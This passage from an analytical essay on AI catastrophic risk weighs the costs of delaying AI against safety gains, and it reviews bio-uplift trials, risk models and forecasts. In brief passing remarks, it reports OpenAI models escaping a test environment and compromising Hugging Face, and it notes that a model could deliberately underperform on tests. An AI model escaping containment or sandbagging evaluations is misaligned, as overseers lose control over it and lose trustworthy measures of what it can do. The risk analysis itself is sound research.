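| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The middle row shows why wealth alone is a poor reason to risk extinction. On its assumptions, an average American already has six-sevenths of the well-being that any amount of money could bring, so even infinite wealth would add little. The value of longer life isn't capped in this way. Extinction takes away years of life and better medicine adds them, so people can trade one against the other. Anyone who argues for accepting a large risk should therefore base the case on medicine or defend logarithmic utility. With logarithmic utility, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite wealth, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

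The thresholds in the table compare launching AI with never launching it, so they concern B and pL rather than the value of a delay. A threshold of 29% does not justify accepting a 20% risk today if another year of work would reduce it to 10%. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be lowered. Houlden's commentary on *The AI Dilemma* (2024) extends the model to include pauses and growth without AI. In August 2025 Houlden reported that a coding error had affected the results on pauses, and that the corrected results favoured a pause in some cases where the original results had not.

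### How much to pay for safety

Delaying a release is one way to reduce risk, and spending money on safety is another. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million in safety policy. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

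Jones then builds a model with a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. At most half of the risk is avoidable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. In the March 2025 draft, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model ten million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was very small or hard to reduce.

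These figures fail the break-even test. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but lowering the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The model appears to include ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk but only one year when calculating the cost. On Jones's baseline assumptions, even the first dollar spent would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

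The simpler calculation is still useful. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost $8,500 per person, which would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.085 percentage points, or about a twelfth of a 1% risk. Jones assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk by only 0.25 percentage points. That may be much too pessimistic about the first few billion dollars, since researchers can start with the most promising work.

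### Counting the people who die while waiting

If longer life is the best reason to accept a risk, deaths during a delay are an important part of what is lost by delaying. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure disease and reverse ageing. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

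The simplest version of the argument again compares launching now with never launching. The average person has about 40 years left to live. Someone who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old would live for about another 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

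Bostrom's timing model is more informative because it amounts to the break-even test with lives on both sides. A person with 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year, so waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by at least about 2.5 percentage points. The required reduction is somewhat smaller when the launch is likely to fail, because people who die waiting then lose less. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%. In both cases, the risk at launch is still almost 19%.

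*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows that other assumptions can greatly change the best delay. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only a hundredth of its value each year, people who care equally about all future years of life should launch at once, but those who discount the future by 3% a year should wait 29 years. Assuming diminishing returns to extra years of life usually has a smaller effect. In one case it changes the best choice from an immediate launch to a wait of 1.1 years. In one scenario with a 50% starting risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if ordinary medicine, without superintelligence, lowers death rates to those of healthy young adults.

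Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a system is built, when researchers can study the system itself. In many of the cases he considers, he recommends building the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. Adding safety tests to his model improves the expected outcome in all eight scenarios he compares. Tests can make people more cautious, but they can also improve the outcome by letting people launch sooner when the results are good. In one scenario, they bring the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%.

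The figure of 170,000 deaths a day applies to a proposed delay only if the system would prevent nearly all deaths as soon as it was released, and if the delay would postpone that by its full length. Under those assumptions, a 90-day delay would result in about 15 million deaths. Neither assumption is likely to be true of one company's next coding model. A developer can also give medical researchers access to a system while keeping it from the general public.

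Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. He also leaves future generations for later work, an omission that affects the result more than most of the numbers do.

### Whether future people count

More than twenty years earlier, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) included future people and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. If humanity could settle the surrounding galaxies, every second of delay would lose the potential for more than ten trillion lives, even on a conservative estimate. Extinction would still be a far greater loss, because galaxies last for billions of years and a short delay would forfeit only a tiny fraction of the possible future. Bostrom calculates that lowering the risk of extinction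 by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Even someone who gives future people full weight shouldn't wait forever, because another disaster could destroy humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this danger against the risk from AI. Suppose other disasters have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, and the risk from AI again starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Humanity's chance of survival is then highest if people wait about 29 years, until the risk from AI is below 1%. When only people now alive counted, the best delay was eight months. Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

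In Jones's 2023 model, giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings infinite wealth, and each doubling of wealth adds half as much to well-being as the last, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when AI doesn't lengthen lives. When AI doubles life expectancy, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would also live longer. The increase assumes that if people don't launch AI now, nobody will ever have those longer lives. If people can launch it later and more safely, future generations lose very little from a delay.

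A decision-maker can also give future people a modest weight. In the 2025 paper, Jones considers counting one future generation as large as the present one, which triples the value of what extinction would destroy. The break-even reduction for spending 1% of GDP over ten years then falls from 0.085 points to about 0.028.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that democratic governments cannot base their policy on the very large value of the distant future, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. This argument is a sensible basis for funding safeguards, but it doesn't settle whether long delays are justified. A safeguard and a long delay might reduce the risk by the same amount, but the delay could make people now alive miss the benefits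 of AI altogether.

### Objections to the calculations

Many people object to putting a price on human extinction. The figure of $10 million a life reflects what people will give up to avoid small risks. It makes little sense for large ones, because it implies that avoiding a 50% risk of death is worth $5 million to each person, more than most people could ever pay. But developers face the trade-off even if they don't state a price. A developer that rejects a $5 billion delay that would lower the risk by one percentage point is treating the catastrophe as a loss of less than $500 billion. Bostrom's 2026 model counts years of life instead of money.

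A better version of the objection is that extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths. Jones acknowledges that his 2023 model treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equal to a 10% chance that everyone dies. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse can use a larger L. If extinction is ten times as bad as the deaths alone, the break-even reduction is one-tenth as large.

The totals also don't show who gains and who loses. Jones notes that poorer people have more to gain from extra consumption, so they should be more willing than rich people to gamble for it. Bostrom similarly argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay. These arguments depend on those people receiving the benefits. If the new treatments are too expensive for them, or the growth goes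 mainly to the owners of AI companies, they take the same risk of death for much less in return. Anyone who argues for speed on behalf of the poor should therefore explain how the gains would reach them.

Finally, the benefits in these models are at least as speculative as the harms. Nobody has seen an economy grow by 10% a year because of AI, or a medicine that lets people live for 1,400 years. The models can account for this uncertainty by multiplying benefits by their probabilities too. If a successful launch has only a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 more years, and otherwise leaves them with 40, it gives them 176 years on average. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to about 77%. If the chance of the longer lives is 1%, the limit falls to about 25%, and most of the expected gain in years comes from that very unlikely outcome.

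The estimates of benefit and harm also have to be for the same system. As Jones points out, AI seems most likely to threaten human existence in the cases where it could also raise living standards enormously. Someone who counts a cure for ageing as a benefit has to estimate the risk from a system powerful enough to find one.

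## Finding evidence for the probability of catastrophe

A break-even probability is useful only to someone who can judge whether the real probability is above or below it. People base that judgement on incidents, controlled trials, tests of a model's abilities, risk models and forecasts. Incidents would be the most direct evidence, but none has been catastrophic, and forecasts of catastrophe rest mainly on opinion. It is easiest to see how these kinds of evidence connect in the case of biological weapons, for which researchers have produced all of them except incidents.

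### Incidents

Analysts of cyberattacks can start from records such as databases of software flaws, reports of breaches and tests against real targets (*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). Analysts of biological attacks have no comparable record. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) notes that no terrorist has yet deliberately caused an epidemic.

Even a good record of small harms is a weak guide to very large ones. Suppose analysts have recorded 1,000 AI-assisted attacks that cost about $1 million each. If attacks become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost, the same period should contain about one attack costing $1 billion. If they become a hundred times rarer, the expected number is 0.001. The analysts can't determine which pattern holds from the small attacks alone.

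AI systems also change over time. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that extrapolating from the deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to today's technology.

Incidents are better evidence that a route to harm exists than of how likely the harm is. OpenAI's models showed that escape from a test environment is possible when they got out of one and compromised Hugging Face. But one escape is very weak evidence of how often escapes will happen, or how often they will end in disaster.

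### Trials of planning

An uplift trial measures how much better people perform a task with a model than with only the other tools they have. Researchers give some participants the model and the others only the internet, then compare the results.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic tested how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan. One group used only basic internet resources, and another also had a version of the model without safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the internet group an average score of 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, a ratio of 2.53. Every participant made at least one error that would have made the plan fail.

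Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would add significant risk. The measured ratio was below 2.8, but the groups were too small for such a narrow margin to be reassuring. If the internet group's true average had been 20%, the ratio would have been about 3.2. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out significant added risk and released the model with stronger safeguards.

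Because the internet group averaged 25%, even perfect scores from everyone with the model would have given a ratio of only 4, below the upper line. The trial therefore could not have shown the significant risk that Anthropic had defined, although it could have failed to clear the model. Anthropic also acknowledged that it did not know how uplift in a written exercise translates into real-world uplift.

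Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues later ran a much larger trial at Amazon, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). They recruited 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some worked only with the internet, and some had the model being evaluated from the start. Others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Experts graded all the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

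Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range for both new plans and revisions of existing ones. Only radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and the model no longer crossed the thresholds in a second round of testing. Such a strict standard makes false alarms rare, but it can miss real help, because a model that greatly improved new plans but not existing ones would not be flagged.

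Small trials are easy to overinterpret. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares Beam with an existing model, Kimi K3. Participants had five hours to write a plan using only their assigned model. Nine of the ten who used Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten who used Kimi. The report acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant, yet concludes that neither model materially helps novices.

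That conclusion is too strong. No group worked with the internet alone, so the trial could not measure uplift over the internet. It was also too small to compare the two models. Even if people using one model were twice as likely to score above zero as people using the other (20% rather than 10%), their group of ten would do no better than the other group nearly 40% of the time.

### A trial in the laboratory

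Nobody can ethically test whether a person could carry out an attack, which is different from planning one. The nearest substitute is a harmless laboratory exercise that requires similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial, which the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025.

In the trial, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked without human guidance on five tasks that model the production of a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of those 77 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

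The finer measures were more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but AI may have reduced novices' chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

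The main result is weak evidence because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A non-significant result would therefore occur about 64% of the time if the odds doubled and 95% of the time if there were no effect. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should lower their probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%.

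The results look very different for computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's 4.16-fold figure for the improvement is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. The UK AI Security Institute also found large effects. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone.

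These findings are compatible with Active Site's. AI seems to help novices much more with reading, analysis and writing than with hands-on lab work. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual technique more easily by watching it.

### From a test score to real harm

Capability tests are cheap to run on every new model and can produce startling results, but they usually leave out the human user. One of the Active Site trial's researchers recalled in an essay for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In the trial, however, novices who could use o3 and other leading models did no better than the internet group at finishing the laboratory sequence.

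Most of the public tests have also become too easy. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* shows models scoring nearly perfectly on most of them and clearly beating human experts. Experts average 22.1% on one set of virology questions, and an earlier Claude model had already beaten that score before Anthropic tested the more capable Opus 4. A test that every new model passes can't distinguish a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one. Easy tests work best for ruling out an ability, since a well-prompted model that fails one probably lacks it.

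*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls capability scores proxies for hazard because they often miss how attackers behave and where people use the model. A score can overstate the danger in several ways. Experts write the questions in technical language that a novice would not know to use, and a novice may not notice a wrong answer. Active Site's trial was much more realistic, but it still gave people a working laboratory and did not require them to obtain materials. An attacker would also have to avoid the police and keep going after failures. Righetti estimates that only about a third of the people who put a month into such a project would persist for three months.

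Scores can also understate the danger. On one set of AI research tasks, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355, lower than the 0.440 scored by an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic suspected this was partly because it had tuned the prompts for the older model. On a virology task, Anthropic tested versions of its models without safeguards, which should have revealed the most dangerous behaviour, but the finished versions did better. Other software can also give a model abilities that tests of the model alone would miss. A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform, and even good prompting would not then reveal what it can do.

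Trials with people have the same problem. Active Site's participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. The models they used are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

How much AI helps an attacker also depends on the attacker's training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers. Trials of novices would miss this. So neither a high test score for a model nor a trial that finds little benefit is enough to establish how much AI would help attackers, and anyone who cites either should say which kind of attacker it represents.

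The gap is smaller in cybersecurity, where a model can attack a practice network using the same tools as a real intruder. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on networks of 25 to 50 machines. Such tests mainly lack defenders who respond and an attacker's reasons for choosing a target.

### Multiplying the steps

A risk model connects test results to harm by splitting an attack into steps and estimating each one. Righetti's model estimates the expected number of successful releases a year by individuals or very small groups who try to cause an epidemic. It multiplies the number of people with the means to try by the proportion who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the proportion who would also overcome the obstacles and defences outside it, and the proportion who would try in a given year.

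Righetti compares a baseline with a future AI system that passes two thresholds. The system must raise by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus within three months, and let them write attack plans that an expert panel rates as satisfactory. The table gives the central estimates, with an arrow wherever AI changes them.

| Group | People with the means | Could succeed in a laboratory | Would overcome other obstacles | Would try in a given year | Releases per year |
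|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 per million | 0.006 → 0.012 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 per million | 0.0016 → 0.034 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 per million | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

(Righetti's tables label the fourth column as the share of people stopped, but the text defines it as a success rate, and that reading fits the published totals much better.)

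The expected number of releases totals about 0.008 a year at baseline and 0.057 with AI. Righetti puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths at 20%. That gives an annual probability of about 0.16% at baseline and 1.1% with AI, close to the 0.15% and 1.05% from Righetti's own simulations. Righetti estimates the added harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion a year. Multiplying the increase in annual probability by the central estimate of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic would give more than 20,000 expected deaths a year.

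Trial results can inform only a few parts of the estimate. A laboratory trial can inform the graduates' success rate, and a planning trial can inform the share who overcome other obstacles, but no trial measures how many people would try. Righetti assumes that better odds would lead twice as many graduates and others to try. Without that assumption, the probability with AI would be about 0.7%, so nearly half of the increase comes from a guess about motivation. Righetti rates the public evidence on motivation as low and suggests that security agencies may have better data.

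If AI made graduates and others 1.4 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, as Active Site's result suggests, and changed nothing else, the model's annual probability would rise from 0.16% to only about 0.18%. At 2.62 times, the top of the trial's interval, it would be 0.23%. The increase is small because people with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk, and this calculation assumes that AI doesn't help them. A trial with trained biologists might therefore change the estimate more than another trial with novices.

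Righetti's 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% at baseline and 0.15% to about 13% with AI. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model and gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but they judged the same model with much the same evidence. As *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues, asking experts can refine such estimates, but nobody can check them against attacks that haven't happened.

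Analysts also use judgement to convert benchmark scores into probabilities, so the probabilities are still opinions even though the scores are measured. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes a method for estimating cyberattack risk in which researchers show experts the hardest tasks a model can solve, then ask how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete a given step of an attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses two cybersecurity benchmarks as inputs to larger models of attacks.

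Risk models are still useful because people who disagree about the total probability have to say which step they disagree about, and researchers can sometimes measure that step.

### Forecasts of an epidemic

Forecasters can also estimate the overall probability directly. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test.

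The experts also considered a scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%, which fell to 0.4% if AI companies adopted protections against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of made-to-order DNA to screen customers and orders. So they expected these safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. A break-even test should use the reduction of 0.85 percentage points rather than the full 1.25%. A developer deciding alone can't count the whole reduction, because only governments can make screening a legal requirement.

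The experts attached a lower risk to AI enabling half of non-experts to make a virus (1.25%) than to AI passing a written test (1.5%), even though the first is a much greater change. They may have taken a high test score as a sign of wider abilities. But the ordering suggests that the difference between the two figures means little, and that the experts had in mind something closer to "several times the baseline".

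Most of the participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. This could mean that the forecast for 2028 should now be 1.5%, or that the test was a poorer sign of danger than the experts had assumed. Active Site's trial supports the second interpretation.

The institute also asked forecasters to predict that trial's results. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028. They also thought an outbreak would be about twice as likely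 if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

Righetti's model gives the same doubling if the success rates of graduates and others rise fivefold. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Righetti drew on the institute's survey to choose the model's inputs and is a senior author of the Active Site study.

### Forecasts of extinction

Estimates of the probability of human extinction depend even more on opinion. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent months exchanging arguments. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The exchange did little to close this gap. The organisers had recruited some of the experts from groups that work on existential risk, whose members probably worry about it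 more than most.

In a survey published in 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about their field's future. The median answer was a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Other respondents gave a median of 10% for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, even though that is only one way it could happen. Because the estimate doubled when the question became narrower, these answers cannot support a decision that depends on whether the risk is 5% or 10%.

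Both sets of answers are also several years old. In its 2025 study and its follow-up on Active Site's trial, the institute asked instead about an outbreak in 2028. Forecasters will be able to check those answers, which nobody will be able to do for a correct forecast of extinction.

### The case against using these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In their view, a probability deserves trust if the forecaster has a large set of similar past events (a reference class), a well-tested theory, or a good record on similar questions. Insurers have the first, and astronomers estimating the chance of an asteroid impact have the second. Extinction caused by AI has no reference class and no tested theory,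 and a good record of forecasting elections or wars doesn't show that a forecaster can tell a very small probability from an even smaller one.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 50 unrelated disasters, and none of them occurs. This would happen about 61% of the time if the forecasts were right, and about 95% of the time if the true chance of each disaster were 0.1%. The record is therefore only weak evidence about whether the forecaster exaggerates tenfold. An error of that size would reverse most of the break-even calculations in the previous section.

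The usual reply is that decision makers who refuse to state a number still rely on one implicitly. In the earlier example of a $5 billion delay and a $1 trillion catastrophe, a government that rejects the delay is acting as though the delay would lower the probability of catastrophe by less than 0.5 percentage points. Critics can challenge that judgement more easily if someone writes it down.

The reply is correct, but people sometimes overstate what it proves. The decision implies only that the reduction is above or below 0.5 points, and it is not evidence for either. Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to treating a survey median as such evidence, and they can do so while accepting that every policy has a break-even point. Their objection also applies to anyone who cites the lack of good estimates as proof that the risk is low.

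This objection has less force against estimates like Righetti's. Natural epidemics are a fair reference class for the number of deaths, and trials can test some of the other steps. Researchers can check almost none of the steps leading to extinction by a superintelligent system in this way. A policymaker can therefore give some weight to estimates like Righetti's, but very little to estimates of the probability of extinction by such a system.

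Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, takes a position between the two sides. He accepts that expert opinion may be the best evidence available when empirical evidence is scarce, but notes that analysts can ask experts for things other than a probability. He also proposes other ways to express uncertainty.

### Being right about progress

AI forecasters do have a track record on shorter-term questions. In October, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had underestimated progress, especially superforecasters and the public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but the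 score had reached 94% by September. In December 2024, the median AI researcher had expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them that its AI had found.

The forecasts' accuracy varied by test. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test.

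People who predicted fast AI progress aren't necessarily right about catastrophe. The questions Todd scores concern abilities, revenue and the economy. Being right about how quickly AI would master mathematics doesn't show that someone knows how many people would attempt an attack, or how well defences would hold. AI's abilities also arrived early without large effects on the world so far, and Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment.

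In Todd's scoring, the superforecasters were among the least accurate at predicting AI's abilities, but they beat the specialists in predicting the result of Active Site's trial, where AI helped less than people had expected. A general habit of expecting little change would explain both results. It would also explain a low estimate of the probability of extinction, whether or not that estimate is correct.

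Suppose experts say that a certain AI ability would raise the risk of an epidemic fivefold and will arrive in the 2030s. Todd's findings about their record are a good reason to plan for it sooner, but not a reason to change the fivefold estimate.

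## Testing whether the conclusion survives changes in the numbers

Most published estimates of AI risk could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so an analyst who has used one value for each input still has to check whether other credible values would reverse the conclusion.

To test whether a conclusion survives changes in the numbers, the analyst varies each input over the range the evidence allows, finds the value at which the decision changes, and asks whether the evidence can show which side of that value the truth is on. *The Green Book 2026*, the UK government's guide to appraising spending proposals, calls this value a "switching value" and tells officials to calculate it at least for their preferred option (HM Treasury, 2026).

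In the earlier example, a delay costs $5 billion and lowers the probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.2%, for an expected gain of $3 billion. The table shows how far each input can move, if the others stay the same, before the delay stops being worthwhile.

| Input | Value in the example | The decision flips if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the delay | $5 billion | above $8 billion |
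| Loss from the catastrophe | $1 trillion | below $625 billion |
| Probability if released now | 1% | below 0.7% |
| Probability after the delay | 0.2% | above 0.5% |

The cost of the delay is the easiest of these to estimate, but even it could plausibly pass its switching value. HM Treasury tells officials to allow for projects taking longer than planned, because they typically do. If a three-month delay stretched to five months at the same monthly cost, the total would be about $8.3 billion.

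The probabilities are a much bigger problem. No trial, risk model or survey of AI risk can distinguish 1% from 0.7%. In Righetti's 90% range for a deliberate epidemic caused with AI's help, for example, the highest value is almost 90 times the lowest. So the calculation doesn't show that this delay is worthwhile, even though it seemed to at first. A delay that cost only $50 million would need to lower the probability by just 0.005 percentage points, so it would still be worthwhile if the estimated reduction of 0.8 points were 100 times too high.

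Changing one input at a time can make a conclusion look more robust than it is. Suppose the delay costs $6 billion, the catastrophe would cost $800 billion, and the delay lowers its probability by 0.7 points. The delay then prevents $5.6 billion in expected losses, which is less than it costs, although none of the three changes alone would have reversed the conclusion. Errors in some inputs are also correlated. A team that has overestimated the risk of releasing now has probably overestimated the risk after a delay too. If the delay removes four-fifths of the risk, the switching value for the risk of releasing now is 0.625% rather than 0.7%.

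Analysts should choose their ranges before they calculate the switching values, because it is otherwise easy to end a range just short of a value that would give an unwelcome answer. If the range for a number includes its switching value, that number is worth researching. Here, a better estimate of how much the delay would reduce the risk would help far more than a better forecast of the benefits lost during the delay.

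### Mean and median

People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe often disagree by several factors of ten, and how an analyst summarises the disagreement can decide the result. Suppose the probability is somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10, with the possibilities spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that it is equally likely to lie in each of the four tenfold bands in that range. The median, which has half of the possibilities on either side, is then 0.1%, while the mean is about 1.1%.

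Expected value depends on the mean probability of catastrophe. Across 1,000 unrelated decisions like this one, the analyst should expect about 11 catastrophes rather than one. The top of the range, from 1% to 10%, contributes 90% of the mean, even though there is only a one-in-four chance that the probability lies there.

For the $5 billion delay that removes four-fifths of the risk, the expected saving is $0.8 billion using the median probability and $8.7 billion using the mean, so an analyst would release now based on the median but wait based on the mean. There is a 70% chance that the probability is below the switching value of 0.625%, so the risk is probably too low to justify the delay, even though the delay is worthwhile in expectation.

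The best-known surveys of AI risk report medians, and using a median in an expected value calculation will usually understate the loss. Adding a range doesn't entirely solve this. HM Treasury warns that confidence intervals and P90 values (the level that 90% of cases fall below) often fail to capture rare, extreme outcomes. In this example the P90 value is 4%, and values above it contribute 60% of the mean. Anyone who reports such an estimate should therefore give the median, the mean and the range, and say how much of the mean comes from the highest values.

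The mean also has a weakness, because a few extreme opinions can determine it. If 99 experts say 0.1% and one says 50%, the mean is 0.6%, six times the median. The one expert may know something the others don't, or may have misread the question, so the analyst has to find out what the highest estimates are based on. If evidence ruled out every estimate above 1% in the earlier example, the mean would fall from 1.1% to 0.14%. Someone arguing against the delay would therefore achieve much more by challenging the high estimates than by pointing out that most experts are less worried.

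### Errors in the argument itself

Varying the inputs won't reveal a mistake in the calculation, in the model it uses or in the theory behind the model. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for such mistakes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind an estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

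The total probability of a catastrophe X is its probability if the argument A is sound, multiplied by the chance that A is sound, plus its probability if A is unsound, multiplied by the chance that A is unsound. A risk assessment gives only the first of these probabilities, P(X | A).

Suppose scientists calculate that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues allow a one-in-a-thousand chance that the scientists' argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the scientists' figure. If the scientists had calculated one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

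A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is more likely too low than too high. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and many flawed papers don't warrant retraction. Errors also occur when the stakes are high and the science is good. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7.

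Particle colliders provide a closer parallel. Before one opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists calculated that it had a less than two-in-a-billion chance per year of producing a form of matter that could consume the Earth. Their argument took about 30 steps, and a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The physicists had relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural particle collisions, but overlooked that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this. Their corrected limit was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

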